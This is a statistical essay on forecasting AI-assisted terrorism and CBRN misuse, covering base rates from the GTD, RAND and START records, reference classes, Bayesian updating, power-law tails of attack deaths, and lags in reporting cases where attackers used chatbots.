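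The database ends in 2020, before ChatGPT's release, because START lost its funding partway through collecting 2021. It also lacks 1993. The Pinkerton company's intelligence service kept the early records on index cards and lost that year's cards before handing over the rest. *Introducing the 1993 Terrorism and Political Violence Dataset* supplies 4,206 separately collected attacks for that year. START collected data on the 1998–2007 attacks years later, after some news sources had disappeared, and improved its methods in 2012. It tells users to adjust for breaks at the start of 1998, in April 2008 and at the start of 2012. Without those adjustments, a forecaster may mistake better record-keeping for more terrorism. *Global Terrorism Database*, an outside user's notes on the data, reports 209,706 entries, about 6 percent of them without a death count.

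RAND, an American research institute, kept a smaller database of over 40,000 incidents from 1968 to 2009. It has since retired the database, but anyone can still download the contents. RAND's *Database Scope* explains that the older part holds only international attacks, in which the attacker was a foreigner or crossed a border, while the part covering 1998 to 2008, called RAND-MIPT, also includes domestic ones. Dividing each database's total by the years it covers gives very different base rates for terrorism as a whole, about 4,200 attacks a year for START's and 950 for RAND's.

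For rarer kinds of attack, START keeps a separate record of events involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports 593 events from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The other 309 were plots that the perpetrators abandoned or the authorities stopped, which the Global Terrorism Database would leave out. Only 28 of the 284 attacks were biological. The 284 attacks together killed at least 546 people. Binder's team uses only public sources and keeps rechecking earlier years, because cases often come to light late.

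The CBRN record leaves out purely criminal cases, which START has begun to collect in a separate list. So far that list holds 71 events with at least 64 deaths. Binder also describes a database of 541 individual perpetrators, 12 of whom each carried out plots that killed five or more people, with 203 deaths in all. All 12 had a criminal motive, so an analyst who estimated the base rate of deadly misuse by individuals from terrorism alone would miss every one of them.

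### One question, many base rates

Suppose the analyst wants the chance that someone who has consulted a chatbot will plot or attempt a CBRN attack next year. The rows below all assume that one perpetrator in ten consults a chatbot. That share is invented, but because it is the same throughout, the rows differ only in their reference class. Each rate is the number of events divided by 35 years.

| Reference class in START's CBRN record, 1990–2024 | Events | Rate per year | Chance of at least one AI-assisted event next year |
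|---|---|---|---|
| All events, including plots | 593 | 17 | 82% |
| Attacks and attempts | 284 | 8.1 | 56% |
| Attacks and attempts outside insurgencies | 162 | 4.6 | 37% |
| Attacks known to have killed someone | 65 | 1.9 | 17% |
| Biological attacks and attempts | 28 | 0.8 | 8% |

Part of this spread exists only because the rows answer different questions. The top row fits the question as asked, since a foiled plot counts as a misuse incident, and rows further down fit a question about deaths alone. But estimates vary widely even for a single question. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites estimates of how often biological crimes and terrorism occur that range from 0.35 to 3.5 a year, which give a 30 to 97 percent chance of at least one next year. Much depends on what each compiler counts as an incident. One of the lists behind that range has 42 incidents of bioterrorism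 between 1972 and 2014, or about one a year, but many of the events in such lists are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. Only one of the 42 killed anyone, so the list's base rate for fatal incidents is one in 43 years, or 0.023 a year.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and nothing about the event determines which frequency is its probability. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That works for life insurance, where even a narrow class has thousands of members, but the narrowest classes for AI misuse have one member or none.

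Choosing which years to average over is also part of choosing a reference class. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* finds 353 incidents, an average of 6.8 a year. The yearly count reached 32 in 2016 and had fallen to between 3 and 5 by 2020 and 2021. A forecaster working in early 2017 would have had to choose between a long-run average and the latest count of 32. The CBRN record shows that such counts vary so much because a few groups produce much of the total. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, accounts for the surge of the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq for that of 2007, and the Islamic State for that of 2014 to 2017. In 1998 a single group in China added 22 events. An average over 35 years mixes periods when such a group was active with periods when none was, and describes neither very well.

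The hardest choice in setting a base rate for AI misuse is whether to treat it as old violence with a new aid or as a new kind of attack. CSIS argues that terrorists mostly stick with what works, and notes that guns and several types of bomb made up over 80 percent of attacks in the last decade. On that view, the right reference class is ordinary attacks, and the analyst only has to estimate what share will involve a chatbot. Drones are a counterexample. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of drone attacks by Mexican cartels that rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, so a forecast based on the 2020 rate would have been too low by a factor of about twenty within a year. So far, hacking with AI agents looks more like the drone case and violence planned with chatbots looks more like the pattern CSIS describes, though there are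 so few violent cases that this could easily change.

### Using several classes at once

Instead of picking one class, the analyst can give each a weight. Take three rates for biological attacks: 0.35, 0.8 and 3.5 a year. If she puts 30 percent on the lowest, 50 percent on the middle one and 20 percent on the highest, her forecast is the weighted average of the three chances, which is 56 percent. (Putting the average rate into the Poisson formula would again give too high a figure, 70 percent.)

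The weights then change with the evidence, as they did for the slow and fast rates in the earlier example. One quiet year would cut the weight on 3.5 a year from 20 percent to about 1 percent, so her poor initial choice of weights would hardly matter after a year or two. But if the candidate rates were once in a hundred years and once in a thousand, her initial weights would strongly affect the forecast for decades.

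Partial pooling estimates the rate of each kind of misuse using data from related kinds as well as its own. Suppose a forecaster follows four kinds of AI-assisted violence for four years and, in this invented example, counts 9 cases of arson, 2 shootings, 1 bombing and no poisonings. She could estimate each rate from its own record, which gives zero for poisonings. She could also give every kind the same rate, 12 incidents over 16 years of combined observation, or 0.75 a year, which ignores the difference between arson and the rest. A hierarchical model falls between the two. It assumes that each kind has its own rate, drawn from a shared distribution whose width can be estimated from the data.

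A simple version of the calculation starts with the four counts, which average 3 and have a variance (a measure of spread) of 16.7. If all four kinds had the same rate, chance would produce a variance of about 3, since Poisson counts have a variance equal to their average. She takes the extra 13.7 as an estimate of how much the underlying rates differ. Dividing it by 16, the square of the four years, gives a variance of 0.85 for the yearly rates. A gamma distribution with that variance and an average of 0.75 (3 incidents over four years) has a shape of 0.66 and an exposure of 0.88 years. She uses it as the prior for each kind, then adds that kind's incidents to the shape and its years to the exposure.

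| Kind of attack | Incidents in 4 years | Rate from its own record | One shared rate | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arson | 9 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.98 |
| Shootings | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Bombings | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Poisonings | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.14 |

Each estimate moves 18 percent of the way from its own record towards the shared average. For poisonings, which had a count of zero, this gives a 12 percent chance of at least one next year. The time-invariant Laplace rule, which doesn't use data on the other three kinds, gives 20 percent. If the counts had been 4, 3, 3 and 2, they would have varied less than expected from chance alone, and the method would have given all four kinds the same rate.

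Pooling doesn't solve the reference class problem, because someone still has to decide which kinds of misuse belong together. If the analyst drops arson, the most common kind, as too different, the remaining counts of 2, 1 and 0 vary no more than they would by chance. The method then pools them completely, at 0.25 a year, and the chance of a poisoning, the rarest kind, rises from 12 to 22 percent. The forecast changes this much because even four kinds give very little information about how much rates differ. A full hierarchical model also treats the width of the shared distribution as uncertain and gives wider ranges, but with so few kinds its answer depends noticeably on the prior for that width.

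### A rate for something that has never happened

Some events have no base rate in any reference class. One is an epidemic that one to five people start deliberately, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and that kills more than 10,000. Nobody has ever done this. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, splits the event into six stages, estimates each one and multiplies the estimates.

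| Stage | Righetti's view of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Number of people with relevant education and enough money | High |
| Share of them with the technical ability | Low |
| Share of those who could carry it through in practice | Medium |
| Share who would try in a given year | Low |
| Chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic | Low |
| Deaths if it does | High |

Multiplying all the rows except the last gives the expected number of such epidemics a year, and multiplying by the last row as well gives the expected deaths a year. Splitting the problem into stages helps because some stages have plenty of data even though the whole event has none. For example, governments count graduates, and historians have long records of natural epidemics.

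Elsewhere he had to use reference classes, several per stage. To estimate how many capable people could carry a plan through, he started with a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 45 percent succeeded. Among lone actors seeking a biological weapon, 10 of 48 succeeded. He then set bounds using events that resemble such an attack too loosely to supply an estimate. Of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War, two injured the president. He used that 6 percent as a floor, since few operations face such heavy security. Of 23 elaborate heists, 18 succeeded, and he used that 78 percent as one of his ceilings, because the thieves were better resourced than a lone attacker.

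The share of people who would attempt an attack is the weakest stage of the estimate, and the reference classes differ most there. About two past CBRN cases in thirty years seemed comparable, or 0.01 attempts a year per million people with the relevant education. Assassination attempts on presidents suggested about 0.1. A survey of biosecurity experts and superforecasters (generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records) produced figures as high as 100 per million for the most highly trained group. Righetti thought some respondents had misread the question, so he treated the survey as an upper limit and settled on values between 0.01 and 0.3, depending on training. Rates based on public records may also be too low. For one toxin, the records show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some experts he interviewed believed that more than ten people a year set out to use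 it.

The stages also depend on each other. Someone who gets through a hard technical stage is probably unusually able or persistent, and so is more likely than most people to get through the next one. Multiplying the whole population's average success rates would therefore give too low an answer. Righetti used his judgement to raise the estimate for the later stage, and left out a formal correlation to keep the model simple enough for others to check.

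His baseline is a 0.15 percent chance of such an epidemic per year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. If AI systems crossed two capability thresholds and no new safeguards were added, he estimates that the chance would rise to about 1.0 percent a year, with a range from 0.15 to 13 percent. He defined each threshold by the result of a controlled test of how much AI helps people with a task. In his model, the number of people able to cause an epidemic grows about elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the people who gain the ability belong to groups that he considers less likely to try.

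Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median was 0.1 percent a year, rising to 0.6 percent. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates before giving theirs, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. Some pairs of reviewers also gave 90 percent ranges that did not overlap.

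Engineers have used staged models for much longer than terrorism analysts, and the record of nuclear power can be used to check them. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares the industry's staged estimates with what happened. The most pessimistic of the usual figures for damage to a reactor's core, one in 10,000 per reactor-year, implied about one event over the history of nuclear power. There had been between three and five, depending on how one counts the reactors at Fukushima. If the expected number was one, three or more events would happen by chance 8 percent of the time and five or more only 0.4 percent of the time, so the strength of the evidence against that estimate depends on the count. According to the paper, the gap was larger for events costing over a billion dollars, whose frequency staged models understated about a hundredfold.

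A staged model can underestimate risk because it covers only the routes its author thought of. Righetti's model covers one type of attacker and one type of attack, and he suggests reading its estimate as a lower bound on total biological risk. Staged models can also overestimate risk, because pessimistic guesses at several uncertain stages multiply into a very pessimistic total. Kempkey and colleagues use a similar model for catastrophic terrorism (attempt rate, success rate and severity) but judge only whether each factor is likely to rise. This avoids false precision, but it leaves forecasters without a rate to update when an incident happens. Righetti provides a figure they can update, though it may be off by a factor of ten.

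### What one incident does to the starting rate

Suppose the analyst adopts Righetti's 0.15 percent a year as her average rate, and one such event then happens within a year. A gamma prior needs a shape as well as an average. If she chooses a shape of 0.5, the exposure must be 333 years, since 0.5/333 is 0.0015. Adding one event and one year gives 1.5/334, or 0.45 percent a year. Her estimate rises from one event in 667 years to one in about 220.

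Tripling sounds far too little, and the arithmetic shows where it comes from. An event in a short period is twice as likely at twice the rate, so it multiplies the weight of each possible rate by the rate itself. When every rate she takes seriously is low, the new average works out as

new average = old average × (1 + (standard deviation / old average)²)

The standard deviation measures how widely her prior spreads around its average. For a gamma prior with shape *a*, the bracket equals 1 + 1/*a*. A shape of 0.5 therefore triples the rate whatever the average was, while a shape of 1 doubles it and a shape of 0.1 multiplies it by eleven.

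The shape of 0.5 was a choice, and it doesn't match Righetti's uncertainty. It puts only a 5 percent chance on rates above 0.58 percent, while his range reaches 1.4 percent. If the analyst instead fits a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, to the two ends of his range, her average rate is 0.39 percent, because the high end raises the average. One event multiplies that by 5.3, to about 2 percent a year.

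All of these priors assume that the rate is low and that she is unsure how low. She might also suspect that her basic picture is wrong, and that many more people are trying, or could succeed, than she believes. Suppose she puts 95 percent on a rate of 0.15 percent a year and 5 percent on a rate of 0.5 a year, or one event every two years. The probability that the low rate is true and produces exactly one event in the year is 0.95 × 0.0015 = 0.0014, and for the high rate it is 0.05 × 0.303 = 0.0152. After one event, the high rate therefore has a probability of 0.0152/0.0166, or about 91 percent. Her forecast of another event the following year is then 36 percent, eighty times the 0.45 percent she would get from the gamma prior with shape 0.5.

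| Prior | Chance of an event in the first year | Weight on the high rate after one event | Chance of an event in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, shape 0.5 | 0.15% | none | 0.45% |
| 0.01% on 0.5 a year | 0.15% | 2% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% on 0.5 a year | 0.19% | 17% | 7% |
| 1% on 0.5 a year | 0.5% | 67% | 26% |
| 5% on 0.5 a year | 2.1% | 91% | 36% |

The size of the update depends on how much the analyst doubted her model before the event. Three of the priors in the table give nearly the same probability for the first year, between 0.15 and 0.19 percent, but after one event they give 0.45, 0.9 and 7 percent. A yearly probability alone therefore doesn't show how far a forecast would move after an attack. A forecaster should also write down beforehand how likely she thinks it is that her model is badly wrong, because after an attack it is easy to misremember having had doubts.

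A rate of 0.5 a year can't describe the past, since 35 years without an event would then have a probability of about one in 40 million. It can only mean that something has changed recently, for instance that AI has removed an obstacle that used to stop nearly everyone. The 5 percent doubt is therefore the analyst's probability that such a change has already happened unnoticed. Evidence about what current models can do can raise or lower it without any attack taking place.

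The record of staged models is also a reason not to set the doubt about them near zero. *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) compares two estimates for a world with 400 reactors. Past accidents imply a major accident every 25 years, and staged models imply one every 2,500. Someone who gave the staged estimate a 95 percent chance of being right and the higher rate 5 percent would raise the higher rate to about 83 percent after a single accident.

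Fukushima led people to very different estimates of the risk of nuclear accidents. If major accidents came independently at a constant rate, a third one after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl would raise the estimated rate by about half. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) found that Fukushima raised the risk of a core meltdown in the following year tenfold. It rejected the assumption that accidents are independent and used a model that lets the rate drift and gives recent years more weight. After a quarter of a century without a major accident, such a model estimates a very low rate, so a new accident raises the estimate sharply. Both results follow correctly from their assumptions, which differ over how relevant the distant past is to the present.

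Years without an event also lower the probability of the high rate. If the analyst had given the high rate a 5 percent probability when ChatGPT came out, four years without an event would have cut it to 0.7 percent. An event in the fifth year would then raise it to 59 percent, whereas an event in the first year would have raised it to 91 percent.

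## How likely is a large attack when only small ones have been seen?

An analyst estimating the risk of an AI-assisted attack that kills a hundred people has only smaller attacks to learn from. Seismologists estimate how often large earthquakes occur by counting small ones, fitting a curve to how quickly the numbers fall as size increases, and extending it to larger sizes. Deaths in terrorist attacks follow a similar curve, so the analyst can try the same method.

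### Heavy tails and the power law

Deaths in attacks vary much more around their average than human heights do. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) illustrates the difference by imagining that American heights kept their average but varied the way attacks do. Nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. In the paper's data, the average deadly attack killed about four people and the worst killed 2,749. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that very large events are rare but not negligible.

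The simplest heavy-tailed curve is a power law. Among attacks that kill at least m people, the share that kill x or more is

P(x or more) = (x/m)^−(α−1)

where α, the exponent, sets how quickly large attacks become rare. Clauset and colleagues estimated it at 2.38 for deaths, and later work on a longer record put it at 2.4. At 2.4, attacks twice as deadly are 2.6 times as rare, and attacks ten times as deadly are 25 times as rare. Of 1,000 attacks that kill ten or more people, about 40 should kill 100 or more, and one or two should kill 1,000 or more.

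### Clauset and Woodard's method

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this regularity to ask whether the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 was a fluke. They used the 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 in the RAND-MIPT database, but removed the New York attack so that it could not influence the estimate of its own probability. The largest remaining event was a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, which killed about 500 people. They then took four steps.

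1. They chose where the tail begins. A power law fits only the larger attacks, so they tried different minimum sizes and measured the biggest gap between the fitted curve and the data above each one. The gap was smallest at ten deaths.
2. They fitted three curves to the attacks above that threshold: a power law, a stretched exponential and a log-normal. The last two eventually fall faster than a power law. A statistical test found no significant difference in how well the three fitted, so they kept them all.
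3. They drew a new list of attacks at random from the real one, allowing repeats, and refitted the curve. They did this 10,000 times. This technique, the bootstrap, measures how far the answer depends on which attacks happened to be in the record.
4. For each refitted curve they calculated the chance F that a single attack in the tail kills fewer than 2,749 people. With n attacks in the tail, the chance that at least one reaches that size is 1 − Fⁿ. They averaged this over all the resampled lists.

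| Curve | Chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold chosen afresh for each list | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Clauset and Woodard put the probability of an attack of that size over the forty years at 11 to 35 percent, which is too high to call it an outlier. The range in the second row is wide because 15 percent of the resampled lists put the threshold at four or five deaths. Those lists gave an average exponent of 2.21, which makes huge attacks more likely. The estimate also depends on the database, and the power law gave 53 percent, with a range from 12 to 85, when they used START's Global Terrorism Database instead of RAND-MIPT.

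A simpler calculation shows why they bothered with a threshold. A power law with exponent 2.4 stretched over all deadly attacks, from one death upwards, implies that 4.0 percent of them kill ten or more people. The true share was 7.5 percent. This version therefore underestimates large attacks and gives only 18 percent for a 9/11-sized one, while the same arithmetic with the threshold at ten gives 32. (JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, had got 23 percent in 2009 from a version without a threshold.)

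### The forecast for 2012–2021

To forecast, Clauset and Woodard also had to estimate the number of future attacks, which was much harder than estimating the curve. Deadly attacks had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They used three scenarios for the average number of deadly attacks a year and kept the threshold at ten deaths.

| Scenario for 2012–2021 | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
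|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: 400 deadly attacks a year | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| Status quo: 2,000 a year | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| Pessimistic: 10,000 a year | 94% | 82% | 64% |

A short calculation approximately reproduces the power-law figure for the status quo. That scenario has 20,000 deadly attacks over ten years. On average, 8.3 percent of past deadly attacks killed ten or more people, which implies 1,660 such attacks. Each has a (2749/10)^−1.4 chance, or about 1 in 2,600, of killing at least 2,749 people. The expected number of attacks that large is therefore 0.64, and the probability of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.64), or 47 percent. The published figure is one percentage point lower because it averages over many fitted exponents.

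No attack in that decade killed 2,749 people, and a fall in terrorism does not explain why. One of the largest was the Islamic State's massacre of 670 prisoners in Mosul in June 2014 (US State Department report for 2014, described by CounterVortex). Attacks peaked at nearly 17,000 in 2014, with more than 44,000 deaths, according to START figures reported by HSToday. By 2019 the number had halved to nearly 8,500 (Miller 2020, *Global Terrorism Overview*). These totals include attacks that killed nobody. If 39 percent were deadly, as in START's records up to 2007, there were about 6,600 deadly attacks in 2014 and 3,300 in 2019. START counts more broadly than RAND did, so by Clauset and Woodard's measure the decade was probably closer to the status quo scenario than to the pessimistic one.

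A decade without another attack on the scale of 9/11 is weak evidence about which curve is right. Under the status quo scenario, the chance of such a decade was 54 percent with the power law and 81 percent with the log-normal. A forecaster who had trusted the three curves equally would afterwards put 26 percent on the power law, 34 on the stretched exponential and 40 on the log-normal. If another 9/11 had happened, her probabilities would have moved about twice as far the other way, to 48, 32 and 20. The outcome is strong evidence against only one combination in the table, the power law with 10,000 attacks a year, under which a decade without such an attack had a 6 percent chance.

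Attacks that kill more than a hundred people are common enough to test the power law better. Security Magazine's *Report Finds 35% Rise in Global Terror Attacks in 2014* (2015) gives State Department counts of two such attacks out of nearly 10,000 in 2013 and 20 out of almost 13,500 in 2014. If 39 percent of all attacks were deadly, the power law implies about 13 for 2013 and 17 for 2014, which is close to the 2014 count but far above the 2013 count. If every attack in both years had been equally likely to kill more than a hundred people, there would have been only about a 1 in 1,400 chance that two or fewer of the 22 happened in 2013. CounterVortex attributes the rise in violence largely to the Islamic State's seizure of territory in Iraq and Syria and to the growth of Boko Haram in Nigeria. The distribution of attack sizes can evidently change within a year when a few groups become much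 stronger.

### What the critics disputed

The journal printed six comments beside the paper, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013). Several criticized the assumption that the death toll of every attack is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. Gill (2013) argued that the database mixes eras of terrorism, since the groups that had attacked Western Europe in the 1970s and 1980s had mostly disappeared and India had become a major target. Schoenberg (2013) pointed out that tolls could follow a power law even if attacks influenced each other, so a good fit does not prove independence. He expected attacks to cluster in time, as earthquakes and their aftershocks do. He added that people react to forecasts of human behaviour, which can make those forecasts false.

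Mohler (2013) noted that the forecasts ran from 4 to 94 percent mainly because nobody knew how many attacks there would be. He fitted a model in which the rate of attacks drifts but tends to return to its average, and forecast between 1,000 and 3,000 attacks with ten or more deaths in 2012–2021, compared with about 1,650 in the status quo scenario. Applying the power law to Mohler's range gives a 32 to 68 percent chance of a 9/11-sized attack.

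White (2013) used assassinations of American presidents to show how badly a short record can mislead. No president had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecaster relying on history would have expected none in the next forty years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902 who extrapolated from those forty years would have expected five in the twentieth century, but there was one.

In their rejoinder, Clauset and Woodard accepted that a more detailed model could include correlations between attacks, and said they had chosen to assume independence, which their method does not require. A later test supports their assumption for the size of attacks. Ross and Markwick (2026), in *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process*, fitted RAND's daily death totals with a model in which each very deadly day makes others more likely soon afterwards. They held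 back the last five years of the record, which ends in 2009, and forecast them. Letting typical death tolls differ between clusters of attacks barely improved the forecast, though the same change helped considerably with stock-market losses and wind speeds. The model's 90 percent range for the deadliest day was 194 to 2,464 deaths above its threshold, and the actual figure was 484. So attacks cluster in time, but their sizes were fairly stable up to 2009. The jump between 2013 and 2014 is a reason not to assume that this stability always holds.

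The other dispute was about how to fit the curve to the deadliest attacks. Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a more flexible curve that includes the power law as a special case, and raised the threshold. The estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack over the forty years was 9 percent with a threshold of ten deaths, 1 percent at 50 and almost zero at 100. They doubted that one could learn much about 9/11 from hundreds of attacks with little more than ten deaths, and compared this to using thunderstorms to predict hurricanes. Mohler found a similar drop for bombings. With a single power law, the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized bombing was 37 percent, but it fell to about 4 percent when he fitted a separate curve to the 43 deadliest bombings.

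The raw counts partly support their doubts. Given 994 attacks with ten or more deaths, the power law predicts about 104 above 50 deaths, 40 above 100 and four above 500. Without 9/11, the record has 102, 33 and one, if Sinjar's death toll just reaches 500. The curve fits well up to 50 deaths and probably predicts too many attacks above 100, although chance alone could produce shortfalls of that size.

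Clauset and Woodard replied that raising the threshold discards data, and that a flexible curve fitted to a few dozen attacks can fit chance patterns in the record. Reich and Porter's near-zero estimate rests on 33 attacks. Clauset and Woodard also preferred the power law because it was the only curve with published explanations of how it could arise. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset, 2009) models terrorist cells as merging and breaking up, which produces an exponent of 2.5. That is a fair reason to start with the power law, but a plausible mechanism for mid-sized attacks doesn't show that the same curve holds up to 3,000 deaths.

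The published ranges are also too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) generated artificial data with a known probability of a huge attack and applied Clauset and Woodard's procedure in six set-ups. In two of them, the 90 percent ranges contained the true probability only 64 and 71 percent of the time.

The choice of curve matters less than it seems for forecasting another 9/11. Even if Reich and Porter are right that the attack came from a process the smaller ones don't describe, that process still produced one event in forty years. With a Jeffreys prior, that record gives a 28 percent chance of another in the next ten years, which is within Clauset and Woodard's range of 19 to 46 percent. A forecaster of AI-assisted attacks has no large attack to count, so her forecast depends on the choice of curve.

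### Ten AI-assisted attacks a year

Suppose, hypothetically, that ten deadly attacks a year involve an AI system in some way. If their death tolls follow the historical curve, an average of 0.83 attacks a year will kill ten or more people. One in 25 of those will kill 100 or more, which is 0.033 attacks a year, or about a 3 percent yearly chance of at least one. Counting past attacks directly, without the curve, gives nearly the same answer. Apart from 9/11, 33 of the 13,274 attacks killed more than 100 people, and applying that share to ten attacks a year gives a yearly chance of 2.5 percent.

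The 3 percent forecast falls between the two earlier forecasts for such an attack, 20 percent from the time-invariant rule and 1.8 percent from a prior of one attack in fifty years. It is consistent with the record, since it implies an 88 percent chance of four years without such an attack. If most of the ten attacks would have happened without AI, most of the 3 percent is risk that would exist without AI.

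The chance of a large attack depends on which past attacks the AI-assisted ones resemble. In the RAND-MIPT data, international attacks had a much heavier tail, with an exponent of 1.93 that held from one death upwards. If ten attacks a year followed that distribution, the yearly chance of at least one killing 100 or more people would be 13 percent.

These figures all assume that AI changes the number of attacks but not their sizes. The best evidence for this is *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009), which followed nearly 400 groups from 1968 to 2008. As groups grew and gained experience, they attacked more often, but their attacks did not become deadlier, and a large attack was as likely to come from a small group as from a big one. If a chatbot works like an extra member of the group, it should add attacks without changing their typical size.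 The power law also held through forty years of new weapons and tactics.

Clauset and Gleditsch argued, however, that people have to plan and carry out each attack, so no group could mass-produce them. They expected hacking to loosen that limit but not remove it. AI agents have since run a good share of the operations in Miessler's ledger of AI-assisted hacking, so the historical curve is a weaker guide for cyberattacks. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that breaches caused by hackers grew larger over the years, with the biggest growing fastest, while breaches with other causes stayed about the same size.

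Differences between weapons are another reason for doubt. Clauset and colleagues found exponents, for deaths and injuries together, of about 2.5 for explosives, 2.4 for firearms and 1.9 for fire. The exponent for chemical and biological attacks was 1.5, but it was estimated from only 19 cases, one of which had an inflated casualty count. If AI led attackers to switch weapons, the overall curve would change even if the curve for each weapon did not.

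The table shows how much a change in the exponent would matter if there were ten deadly attacks a year and 8.3 percent of them still killed ten or more people.

| Exponent | Yearly chance of an attack with 100 or more deaths | Yearly chance of an attack with 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 (historical) | 3% | 0.13% |
| 2.4, with twice as many attacks | 6% | 0.26% |
| 2.2 | 5% | 0.33% |
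| 2.0 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1.8 | 12% | 2.1% |

Doubling the number of attacks doubles the risk at every size, while lowering the exponent raises the risk of the largest attacks most. A fall from 2.4 to 2.0 multiplies the chance of an attack that kills at least 100 people by 2.5, and of one that kills at least 1,000 by more than six. The expected number of deaths rises even faster. Among attacks with ten or more deaths, the average toll is 35 at an exponent of 2.4 and 60 at 2.2, and at 2.0 the formula has no finite average. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that the average toll of recorded wars is similarly well below the true average, because the rare wars that dominate the average are mostly missing from the record.

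Whether AI would lower the exponent depends on how plots grow and fail. In a simple model by Clauset and colleagues, the potential size of an attack grows at a steady percentage rate during planning, with a constant risk that planning ends because police catch the plotters, they give up, or they strike early. The exponent is then 1 plus the rate at which planning ends divided by the rate at which the attack grows. At an exponent of 2.4, that ratio is 1.4. If AI doubled the speed of planning and police took as many months as before to notice, the ratio would halve and the exponent would fall to 1.7, below the last row of the table. If the risk of being caught comes with each step instead of each month, faster planning would double both rates and the exponent would stay the same. Chat logs that expose plotters would raise the exponent.

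The analyst can't wait for enough AI-assisted attacks to estimate their exponent directly. The standard error of an exponent α estimated from n attacks is about (α − 1)/√n, so she would need about 49 attacks with ten or more deaths to distinguish 2.4 from 2.0 by two standard errors. At 0.83 such attacks a year, that would take 59 years. The method works faster in a war, where deadly events are frequent. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) treats a marked drop in the exponent over a short window as a sign that fighters are combining into larger units and that big attacks have become more likely. For AI-assisted attacks, she will have to rely on foiled plots, which can show whether people who use AI get further before police stop them.

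## How many incidents have happened but not been reported yet?

The analyst's count of three incidents in two years includes only those that were public on the day she looked. Other incidents from that period will surface later, some never will, and one of her three may have had nothing to do with AI. She can use the incident record itself to correct for late reports, but she needs outside evidence to correct for undetected and wrongly labelled cases.

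### From the act to the public record

Before a forecaster can count an AI misuse case, the developer, the victim or the police have to notice it, and an investigator has to establish what AI did. A police briefing, a court filing or a developer's threat report then makes the case public, and an editor or a program adds it to a database. The reporting lag is the time from the act to its appearance in the public record.

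The lag between an incident and its disclosure can be less than a week. On 7 January 2025, six days after a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel, Las Vegas police disclosed that he had used ChatGPT, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). He had died in the attack, so the disclosure could not prejudice a trial.

The ChatGPT conversations in the Florida State University shooting case took about a year to become public. A gunman killed two people and wounded six there in April 2025, as PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* recounts. Prosecutors listed more than 270 OpenAI images and ChatGPT conversations as exhibits in a filing dated 31 July 2025, according to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim*. Local stations obtained the conversations in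 April 2026, and WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) described them. A list of mass shootings would have included the attack on the day it happened, but a list of AI-assisted attacks compiled at the end of 2025 would almost certainly have missed it.

A developer can act on a warning sign long before the public learns of it. Months before the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI banned the alleged attacker's account, but the attacker opened another one, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). The contents of the chats took longer to emerge. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that ten months after the attack, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to release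 them with most redactions removed. Analysts who count only cases in which AI gave real help need the chats, so they face a longer lag than analysts who count any use of AI.

| Case | When it happened | When AI's role became public |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas explosion | 1 January 2025 | 7 January 2025 |
| Florida State shooting | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | February 2026 | By April 2026, with the release of the chats ordered in December |
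| Cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report | Disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
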